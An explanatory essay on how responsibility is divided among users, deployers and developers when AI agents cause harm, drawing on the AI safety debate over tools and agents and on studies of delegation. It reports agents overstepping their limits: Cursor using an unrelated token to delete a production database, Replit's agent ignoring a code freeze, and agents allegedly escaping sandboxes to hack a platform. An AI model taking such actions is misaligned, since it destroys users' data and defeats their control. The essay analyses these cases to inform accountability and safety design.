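# Responsibility when people call AI a tool but rely on it as an agent

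## The parties, the kinds of responsibility and an example

When an AI system's output or action injures someone, who should answer for it is both an ethical and a legal question. The usual candidates are the person who used the system, the business that put it into service and the company that built it. AI agents have made it harder to choose among them. A tool's effects depend on a person choosing both the goal and the means, whereas an AI agent chooses at least some of the means to a goal and acts on them with limited supervision. Many people call such systems tools but let them do work that nobody checks, and it is unclear what should happen when that work goes wrong.

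### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live store of its customers' records. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

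Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which roughly means that its login details did not work. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that gives access to another company's service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to tell Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Nobody had asked Cursor to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds and, as far as Crane could tell, also erased the recent backups.

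Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete production data. Railway's engineer Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but its process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". In both accounts, the token allowed far more than the job needed, and Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

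On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, puts the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable but had not destroyed them. The harm was a disrupted weekend and a lot of manual work, much less than the permanent loss of three months of bookings that Crane first feared.

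When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it produced a long apology that included the line "I violated every principle I was given". The apology got more attention than it deserved. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. The apology is weak evidence about why the deletion happened, and it does not make the agent a party that can be held accountable.

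### Who held which place

The *user* is the person who gives the AI a task or asks its advice. Here that was somebody at PocketOS, though Crane does not say who typed the instruction. The *deployer* is the business that puts an AI system into service for its staff, its customers or the public. PocketOS was the deployer because it used Cursor on its own code and wrote project rules for it. The *developer* is the company that builds the AI model or system. This case has two developers, Anthropic for the model and Anysphere for Cursor, the product around it. The rental firms and the travellers at their counters were injured third parties, because the deletion harmed them and they had no say in whether PocketOS used an agent.

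The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page sorts the parties in much the same way. It lists Crane and PocketOS as deployers, and Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers. It also lists PocketOS as harmed, along with its customers and the car rental businesses. Railway's programming interface and storage volumes appear as "implicated systems", but the company itself is not listed. This is an awkward gap, because Railway's design did a lot to turn a bad guess into an outage. A supplier whose service an agent acts upon is not the user, deployer or developer of the AI, so any rule that covers only those three will be hard to apply to it.

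PocketOS was the deployer, the victim and, through its staff, the user. Such overlaps are common, and they change what the parties have to settle. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had Claude renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He was both the user and the person who suffered the loss. If the files had been permanently lost, no outsider would have needed compensation, and the dispute would have been over how to divide the loss between Baude and Anthropic.

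A developer can also be the user of its own agents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in California in November, alleges that in July hundreds of agents escaped supposedly protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's online platform. If that is right, OpenAI both built and ran the agents. The objections that the user should have watched them and that the developer should have built them better then apply to the same company, and the victim is a business that never chose to use them.

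PocketOS used Cursor for *delegation*, which means handing a decision or an action to an AI, whether or not the user describes it that way. (*Reliance* is acting on an AI's output, so a person can rely on advice without delegating the action that follows.) PocketOS delegated a job in a test environment. It did not, in any ordinary sense, delegate the destruction of its own records. But whoever gives an agent a goal also gives it the choice of steps, and Abdelwahab concedes that with agents the link between what a person asks for and what the system does is "looser". Much of the disagreement about this case is over whether delegating the job makes PocketOS answerable for the step nobody asked for.

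### Four things called responsibility

The parties disagreed within days about who was responsible. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model maker's share for another post. Cooper described the culprit to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Many onlookers blamed Crane, a view reflected in the title of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"). Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as those about the token, but a good part of it comes from using "responsibility" to mean several different things.

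The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated the main senses of "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts four of them to AI systems: causing a harm, having had the duty to prevent it, deserving blame for it, and having to pay for it.

**Causing the harm.** Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was *a* cause, not which cause mattered most. They suggest the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. One such set for PocketOS would be the following.

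- The agent sent a command to delete that volume.
- The command carried a token that Railway accepted.
- Railway's interface carried out deletions immediately.

The agent's command, the token that Crane had left in a file and the interface that Railway had built were each a cause of the outage, because removing any one of them would have prevented it. The test works here, but it identifies too many parties to settle who should answer for the outage.

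**Having had the duty to prevent it.** Porter and colleagues call this role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. In their scheme, an AI system can have tasks, but only people and institutions can have moral and legal duties. Several parties plausibly had such a duty at PocketOS. The firm owed its customers some care over its keys and backups. Railway arguably should have made an irreversible command harder to send by accident, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's blog post as appearing to admit some culpability for this. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy production environments, and a company that advertises a safeguard has some duty to make sure it works.

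A duty must also be one that somebody can carry out. Porter and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a human to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly. Expecting someone to stop a nine-second deletion with no confirmation step is at least as unrealistic. If PocketOS failed in a duty, it failed earlier, when it left a powerful token within the agent's reach. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, describes three ways such duties go wrong: nobody assigns them, two parties each hold them, or nobody communicates them. The problem with the token looks like a failure to communicate. Railway left customers to choose the right level of access, and Crane did not know there was a choice.

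**Deserving blame** takes more than causing harm, and usually more than missing a duty. The normal conditions include knowledge and control. If Crane didn't know what the token could do, leaving it in a file was a smaller failing than it would have been had Crane known. A critic can fairly reply that anyone who lets an agent work near live systems ought to find out first which keys it could reach. But that reply is about what Crane should have known, which can't be settled by identifying who caused the deletion.

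**Having to pay.** *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for or make good a harm, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. The standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's mistake. The sources differ on whether the liable party must have helped cause the harm. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* allows that a party can be vicariously responsible (answerable for someone else's wrong) without having contributed causally. The second view fits the employer better, since someone must have caused the harm but it need not be the party who pays.

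Each of the four kinds of responsibility can fall on a different party in a single case. Suppose PocketOS had promised its rental firms in writing that their booking records would always be available. The agent's command caused the outage. Suppose also that Railway had the clearest duty to make deletions reversible. An engineer at PocketOS who knew what the token could do, and left it in the file anyway, might deserve most of the blame. PocketOS would have to pay the rental firms because it made the promise, but it could then try to recover the money from Railway if their contract allowed that. Contracts can shift liability in this way through warranties, indemnities and caps, as Solicitors Journal explains, but they are much less use to victims who never signed one, such as a traveller stranded at a rental counter who had no contract with Railway.

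The agent appears in that list only as a cause, and legally it cannot be anything more. Porter and colleagues write that no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, so nobody can sue one or collect damages from it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the same position in July 2026 in a non-binding legal statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, on accidental AI harms under English private law. The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), but holds that AI cannot be liable in its own right. The law firm Freshfields describes this as the starting point for the rest of the reasoning. The California plaintiffs accuse AI agents of cyberattacks and of a false report to the police, but they name only organisations as defendants.

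Porter and colleagues also argue that an AI cannot be morally responsible because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Not everyone will accept that reason, since some philosophers say much the same about people, but the legal conclusion does not depend on it.

Courts therefore look for a person or company behind the software, but finding one gets harder as the software makes more of the choices. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose mistake that was. A majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but it would help little with PocketOS, because no programmer at Anysphere or Anthropic wrote an instruction to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a customer's volume.

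### What the system is, what the user calls it and how the user treats it

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that it did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. Lemkin wrote on X, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool", and then asked how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders". People do not usually give orders to a tool or complain that it disobeyed them, so Lemkin had been dealing with Replit as something closer to a member of staff, even while calling it a tool.

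Calling an AI system a tool can mix up three questions: what the system is, what the user says it is, and how the user treats it. What the system is depends on how it works and how someone has set it up, including whether it picks its own steps and whether it needs approval before it acts. Autonomy comes in degrees, and one product can operate at several of them. Cursor, for instance, markets a Plan Mode that limits its agents to reading files until a person approves more. What the user says about the system may be a considered belief, a habit of speech, or a line from an advertisement. The user's conduct shows how they treat it, especially whether anybody checks what the system proposes before it happens.

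What people call an AI may not match how they use it. Someone who calls Cursor a tool but leaves it running overnight with access to live data has delegated decisions about how to do the work. If they instead read and approve every command, they keep those decisions and are using Cursor as a tool, even if they call it a colleague.

The same person may also describe one event in different ways. In the post on X, Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". Four days after the deletion, Crane told ABC News that "we're all using these tools", then worried that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and in the next sentence calls it a next word predictor. There is no need to suspect either of them of bad faith, since most people talk about AI this way. But the choice of words affects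 who seems to be to blame. Calling the agent a "tool" suggests that the blame lies with whoever was using it, while "rogue" directs blame away from every human involved. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" attributes the misbehaviour to the AI but also identifies the AI as PocketOS's.

The user's description of the AI as a tool cannot change what caused the harm, because Railway's interface would have carried out the same command whatever anyone at PocketOS called Cursor. It might affect who is to blame. A user who insists that an agent is only a tool has arguably claimed to be the one choosing how the task is done, and is badly placed to blame the AI afterwards. But the same description might instead show that the user honestly misunderstood the product. If the developer had described the product misleadingly and caused that misunderstanding, some of the blame would move to the developer.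 It is harder to say whether the user's description can change anyone's duties, or determine who compensates a third party who never heard it.

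## The tool-versus-agent distinction in AI safety

AI safety researchers were arguing about tools and agents more than a decade before the Cursor deletion at PocketOS. They worried that a very capable AI might cause a catastrophe, and hardly mentioned compensation. But their argument required them to work out what difference it makes when a person stands between a computer's answer and an action. Anyone dividing up responsibility for an accident like the one at PocketOS needs to know that too.

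### Karnofsky's tool

The debate took shape in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute, a small research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The Institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, and that it would act in pursuit of some goal, so safety would depend on giving it the right one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) replied that such an AI need not act at all.

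The example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would do best on some measure, given the data. They differ in the second step:

- A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.
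- An agent carries out the action.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to install. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software, and expected the same of future general-purpose AI.

A later forum post, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the appeal of tool AI with an example. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans: kill everybody or cure all diseases. A tool would only list the plans, and a person would choose the cure, whereas an agent might start killing people before anyone had reviewed its plan.

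Karnofsky also allowed that a tool could gain some autonomy over time, at least in collecting data. Developers could drop particular steps of human review once they had seen that those steps worked as intended. A lot of delegation happens this way. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described first writing a program that answers a question, then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator said they had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors.

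### Yudkowsky and Branwen against tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, accepted that Karnofsky's suggestion might be right but denied that it was obvious or easy. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that a general-purpose version of Google Maps would need four components that nobody knew how to build. It would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan to the user. A fault in any of these components could produce harmful advice, even if the system never took any action itself.

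Explaining an AI's recommendation is the hardest part of relying on human review to catch mistakes. The chess computer Deep Blue based the moves it recommended on a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may have to trust the answer because they can't confirm for themselves that the protein would even fold as predicted.

Requiring the AI to give understandable answers creates a different problem, because it might then choose its explanations for their effect on the listener. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and so satisfies the measure the programmers wrote down.

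Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input. The programs people notice are the ones that need their approval. In most cases, engineers leave out human advice because getting it takes too much time or effort, or because it adds too little.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* turns this observation into an economic argument. A process can go no faster than its slowest step, and when AI and people work together, that step is increasingly the person's. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

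The pressure to remove the person who checks an AI's work grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to draft something and a person takes one minute to check it. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time, and a careful business might well decide to keep it. If a better model drafts the same thing in ten seconds, dropping the check saves about 86% of the time.

The person may also make the result worse. Branwen writes that in "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007, and that some of these mistakes were as trivial as a misclick.

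Branwen's other argument is that agents can perform better because an AI that can act can also choose what to learn from. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. This is a reasonable argument about performance, but it doesn't show that agents are safe, since an agent that could have stuck to advice may still do something else.

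In April 2023 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, revisited the dispute. Karnofsky's view looked fairly good then, since the best chatbots were far more general than Google Maps and mostly just answered questions. Companies then connected models of much the same kind to web browsers and command lines. Salesforce aimed to deploy one billion agents by the end of 2025, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Yudkowsky and Branwen were right about what people would choose, but Karnofsky was right that the second step can be a setting. Cursor's read-only Plan Mode is close to what he had in mind.

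### Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* offers a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. Drexler describes general AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating text or designing a circuit. One service would develop new ones. Together the services could do almost anything, but none would need broad, long-term goals of its own. Branwen, who disagrees, summarises the economic claim as narrow tools winning out despite the benefits of agency.

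Splitting a system into services may reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it doesn't make it easier to work out who is responsible for an accident. Railway's programming interface was a narrow service that executed commands exactly as given, and the outage happened because it accepted a command from another company's software.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal called "Scientist AI." Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop it. Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. It would estimate how likely something is to be true, or to happen if someone took a particular action, whereas Karnofsky's tool searches for the best action to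 recommend. Scientist AI would have no goals for how people respond to its answers, so it should have no reason to choose an answer for its effect, as in Yudkowsky's disease example. It is not yet known whether developers can train a very capable system to work this way.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if that chance were above a set limit. If PocketOS had used such a guardrail with a limit of 1%, and Scientist AI had put the chance that Cursor's command would destroy live data at 30%, the command would not have reached Railway. This might work much better than a tired engineer clicking "approve". But a person or company would still have to choose the limit, and a limit of 50% would have let the deletion through.

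### When the user always follows the advice

The most serious objection to relying on the distinction is that it may collapse in use. One of the commenters on Karnofsky's post saw this early, warning that people could follow big and complicated plans without really understanding them. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent causes harm because its choice of action determines what happens.
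2. An equally capable tool, given the same data and measure of success, arrives at the same choice and recommends it.
3. The user always does what the tool recommends.
4. The tool's choice therefore determines what happens, just as the agent's would.
5. The tool and the agent therefore have the same effects, and the tool is no safer.

The argument is valid, so its strength depends on how often the second and third premises are true. The second is a simplification, because a good tool displays alternatives and a person can't carry out every plan. No human trader, for example, could place a thousand orders a second. How closely people follow advice varies widely with the task and the person. Branwen expects people to check a system less as they come to trust it, which would make the third premise true more often over time.

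A route planner is the standard example of a tool, yet Branwen argues that Google Maps has in effect evolved into an agent. Drivers ask for directions to follow them. When thousands do so, the app changes the traffic it is predicting, and it can slow everyone down by sending each driver along the route that looks fastest for that driver alone. Google also learns from how users respond. Branwen therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent". For any one driver, though, the distinction between tool and agent still partly holds. Someone who otherwise follows every instruction will usually stop at a flooded road because they can see water that the app doesn't detect.

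**A diagnosis aid** gives a doctor a list of possible illnesses and how likely each one is. The doctor usually has time to examine the patient or order another test, and the third premise is false for a doctor who does so. If the aid finds a pattern in a scan that no human can see, the doctor has much less evidence to check the diagnosis against. They can still ask whether it fits the patient's other symptoms, but they are close to taking the answer on faith.

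A coding agent can count as either a tool or an agent, depending on whether the user reads each command before it runs. It is harder to classify when the user gets an approval request every few seconds and presses the same key each time. That user formally decides everything, but in practice the third premise is true of them.

The best reply to the collapse argument is that a pause for a human decision is worth having even if the human rarely refuses. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 20 would cause serious harm, and the user refuses only five, all of them harmful. That user follows the advice 99.95% of the time but still prevents five of the 20 harms. Another user who refuses 500 recommendations at random would, on average, prevent only one. How often people accept advice is therefore a poor guide to whether the pause does any good, because that depends on whether they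 refuse the harmful recommendations.

How much safety a pause for human approval adds depends on conditions that the tool-agent distinction leaves out. The user needs enough time to think, the authority to say no, and some information that doesn't come from the AI, like the driver's view of the flooded road. Without these, the pause adds delay and formal human approval but very little safety. Yudkowsky ended his 2012 reply by calling for a precise account of what a person gains by approving an AI's suggestion, and admitted he hadn't got very far with one.

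### Degrees of agency

More recent writers have mostly given up on sorting systems into two boxes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define AI agents by their ability to take "goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". This does not require beliefs or desires like a human's. They rate systems on four dimensions, which are roughly as follows:

- *Autonomy* is how far the system can act without outside direction.
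- *Efficacy* is how much it can affect its surroundings.
- *Goal complexity* is how complicated the goals it can pursue are.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings it can handle.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can only play Go. A Waymo car also does only one kind of job, but on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone. The original ChatGPT could discuss almost anything but could only display its answers. Asking what each system could do to a bystander seems more useful than asking which is really an agent.

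*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. A highly capable agent that must ask before each step has much less autonomy than a simple program that runs calculations all day in the background.

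Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate them with a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI. The table below instead uses the job Cursor was doing at PocketOS, which was getting past a login problem in a test environment.

| Level | User's role | How the repair would go | Chance to stop the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An engineer does the repair and asks the agent for suggestions | The engineer would have to order the deletion |
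| 2 | Collaborator | The engineer and the agent agree a plan and divide the work | The engineer can see the agent's work and take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the repair and asks the engineer for advice or missing information | The engineer can object when consulted, or pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only before certain risky steps | The engineer can refuse, if deletion counts as one of those steps |
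| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and the engineer can only watch | Practically none, in nine seconds |

PocketOS's trouble began with a credential mismatch. Feng and colleagues write that a level 3 agent asks the user for help when it lacks sign-in credentials. Cursor searched for a token instead. On that step, at least, it behaved like a level 4 or 5 agent, whatever level its developer or PocketOS had intended.

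When a Level 4 agent must consult the user also depends heavily on how the level is defined. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, has the agent seek approval in specified risk scenarios. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has it turn to the user only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve. Under the first definition, Cursor had to ask only if somebody had thought to list deletions as a risk scenario. Under the second, it had no need to ask, because it found a token and so "resolved" the blocker.

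People may not use a product as its developer intended, which weakens any scale based on design. An engineer who accepts every suggestion from a level 1 assistant without reading it has given up most of the control that level 1 is supposed to preserve. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" for agents. A buyer could use such a certificate to see how much supervision a product allows for, but a court would need other evidence of how much the buyer actually supervised it.

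### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

A developer can also try to keep a capable model under human control by shaping how it behaves, without reducing what it can do. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). The draft's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). It forbids models from carrying out offensive cyber operations or trying to evade human oversight. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

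An earlier essay, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, explains the thinking behind the code. The company wants very advanced AI that tends towards particular domains and does not have "high degrees of autonomy", which sounds a little like Drexler. But the code accepts that models will act and tries to make them subordinate while they do, rather than turn them back into tools. A subordinate model still chooses some of the means, much as an obedient employee does.

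It is unclear whether such a code would have saved PocketOS's database. The rule against evading human oversight would cover a model that bypassed an approval step, but Railway's interface had no such step. The rule would have helped only if the model had also applied it to borrowing a token that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS had also written project rules for Cursor, and they did not prevent the deletion. Nobody could test the effect of Microsoft's draft, because the company had not yet used it in training. Woollacott reports that Microsoft planned to revise the draft in late 2026 and use the revised version from 2027.

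### What this means for responsibility

If agency comes in degrees and depends partly on how people set up and use a system, then what the product is called can't settle who is responsible. Suppose three businesses buy the same coding assistant. The first gives it access only to test data, and its engineers read each command. The second switches off the approval requests and leaves it running overnight. The third keeps the requests on, but its engineers approve them all unread. The assistant is effectively a tool in the first business, an agent in the second, and a tool only formally in the third.

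Different people made those arrangements, too. In the second business, a manager may have decided that nobody would be able to refuse a command. In the third, the engineers could have refused the requests and didn't, unless the requests came too fast or were worded too obscurely for any engineer to judge. In that case, some of the responsibility goes back to the developer who designed the requests. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a similar division within the company, whose internal standard now has separate chapters on the responsibilities of developers and deployers.

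Even when the collapse argument succeeds, it shows only that a tool and an agent had the same effects. Responsibility also depends on who could have prevented those effects, and when. Someone who follows bad advice could have refused it at the moment of acting, while someone who lets an agent run had their chance earlier, when they chose its permissions and decided whether it had to ask for approval. In the PocketOS case, it therefore matters who allowed Cursor to send commands without approval, and whether they chose that setting or kept the default.

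## What users say about AI and what they hand over to it

Researchers have recently begun to compare what people say about their use of AI with records of what they ask it and let it do. People mostly describe themselves as more in charge than the records suggest. The size of this gap is uncertain because few researchers have surveyed the same people whose records they hold. There is also more than one possible explanation for the gap.

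### Anthropic's interviews and its logs

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI and their work: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The company's model Claude conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. Sixty-five percent of participants described AI's main role as augmentation, where AI collaborates with a person on a task, and 35% described it as automation, where AI does the task directly. When Anthropic sorted real Claude conversations into the same two categories, it classified 47% as augmentation and 49% as automation, and couldn't classify the rest.

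Anthropic offers several explanations for the difference. The participants came from crowdworking platforms (though all had another main job), so they may differ from the people in the logs. They may also use other companies' AI for some tasks. A conversation can look more automated than the work was, because the user may edit the output after the chat ends. An accountant might ask Claude for a letter, check it carefully and rewrite half of it, but the log would end with Claude's draft. Finally, participants may report their habits inaccurately or see their use as more collaborative than it is.

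The interview figures are also shares of people, each of whom named AI's main role, while the log figures are shares of tasks. Suppose 100 professionals each bring ten tasks to an AI. Sixty-five of them collaborate with it on six tasks, and the other 35 collaborate on only two. If everyone answers truthfully, 65% will say that AI's main role is augmentation. But the whole group will have collaborated on only 460 of its 1,000 tasks, or 46%, close to the share in Anthropic's logs.

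Another difficulty is that Anthropic (2026) counts some conversations as automated that many people would call working together. The category includes conversations where the user gives an instruction and little else, but also those where the user asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version.

Logged use has since moved back towards augmentation. Anthropic (2026) put the split for November 2025 at 52% augmentation and 45% automation, and the trade site PPC Land reports 53% augmentation for February 2026. The November figure is closer in time to the interviews, and using it narrows the gap between the interviews and the logs from 18 percentage points to 13. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that anyone misdescribes their own use.

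### Asking an AI what to think or do

A better test compares what people say with their own records. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) did this for personal questions that have no verifiable answer, such as whether to leave a job. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The paper defines "oracle" use as asking the model for a judgment, a decision or finished words, rather than for help in reaching one's own. The table below lists the paper's eight roles, with examples adapted from it.

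| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer: list common reasons for procrastination |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: was my manager unfair to me? | Deliberator: what might make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: plan my evening | Strategist: give me some options for this evening |
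| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: write a text saying I can't come | Editor: make my draft warmer |

Fifty-two regular users of ChatGPT or Claude in the United States ran their chat histories through a tool that Cheng and colleagues had built. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Before seeing any results, the participants ranked the roles by how often they used AI in each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the messages. In an earlier check on other examples, it had agreed reasonably well with two human annotators.

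Only 12 of the 52 users correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked Deliberator second and Decision-maker third, but in the logs Decision-maker came first and Deliberator second from last.

Participants erred mostly in one direction, underrating their use of oracle roles and overrating their use of non-oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a participant's top three in the logs, the participant had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. When participants ranked a non-oracle role in their top three, it was in the bottom three of their logged use 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle roles. Poor memory alone should produce errors in both directions at similar rates.

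Some of the discrepancy could still come from the categories. Someone might ask why they procrastinate, or ask for a list of common reasons, in the same frame of mind, but only the first counts as oracle use. In two public collections of chats that Cheng and colleagues also analysed, over 90% of the personal questions about what to believe counted as oracle use. If participants thought of such questions as a way to explore a problem, their self-reports would appear to understate oracle use. This explanation is weaker for questions about choosing an action, because the same public chats split fairly evenly between the two kinds of request, and participants still underestimated how often they asked for a decision.

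After seeing the analysis alongside examples from their own prompts, 51 of the 52 participants accepted it as accurate in their written comments, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another felt "a little gross" about asking what to do more often than asking for help in working it out. The analysis came from an AI, and people who ask AI for too many verdicts may also accept this one too readily, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence.

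Twenty-three participants said they used AI more than they would like, but 25 said they used it about the right amount. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants for one change they would make, 19 said they would use AI less as an oracle, seven wanted to expand their use of AI and six planned no change. The participants were an unusual group, since only 139 of the 932 people who started the survey used AI for personal matters often enough to qualify, and most of those never completed the study.

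### How often people hand over personal decisions

A user who asks an AI for a decision may ignore the answer, so the request alone does not show reliance. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "AI delegation" only for cases where someone incorporates an AI's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. The paper concludes that nobody has yet established how common such delegation is, because most existing studies cover willingness or self-reported use.

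In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Claude rated the conversations for several kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a chat leaves someone with false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values. Two of the ratings come close to measuring delegation. One covers value-laden decisions and actions that the user hands to the AI, such as what to write to a partner, and the other covers moral judgments. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

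| Level | What the user does | Decisions and actions | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Asks for the AI's view but keeps authority | 1 in 47 | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly hands over significant decisions, or has the AI rule on right and wrong | 1 in 113 | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Hands over many decisions in different areas of life, or moral judgment generally | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 2,100 |

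The mild cases hardly count as delegation, since the user still decides. Excluding them, a little under 1% of conversations involved handing over decisions or actions of this kind. The share is small partly because around 40% of the conversations with Claude involved software development, where all these risks were rare. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had a moderate or severe rating for beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

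A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people do this at least once. If someone has 100 conversations a year, each with an independent 1% chance of involving such a handover, the chance of at least one is about 63%. The real figure is probably lower, because the same users tend to come back for this kind of guidance.

These users were seldom pushed into handing over decisions. They asked what to do or say and usually accepted the answer with little argument. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and says Claude went along when it could have redirected them. This matters for blame because a user who asks for a script has made a choice, even though the developer can still train its model to respond differently.

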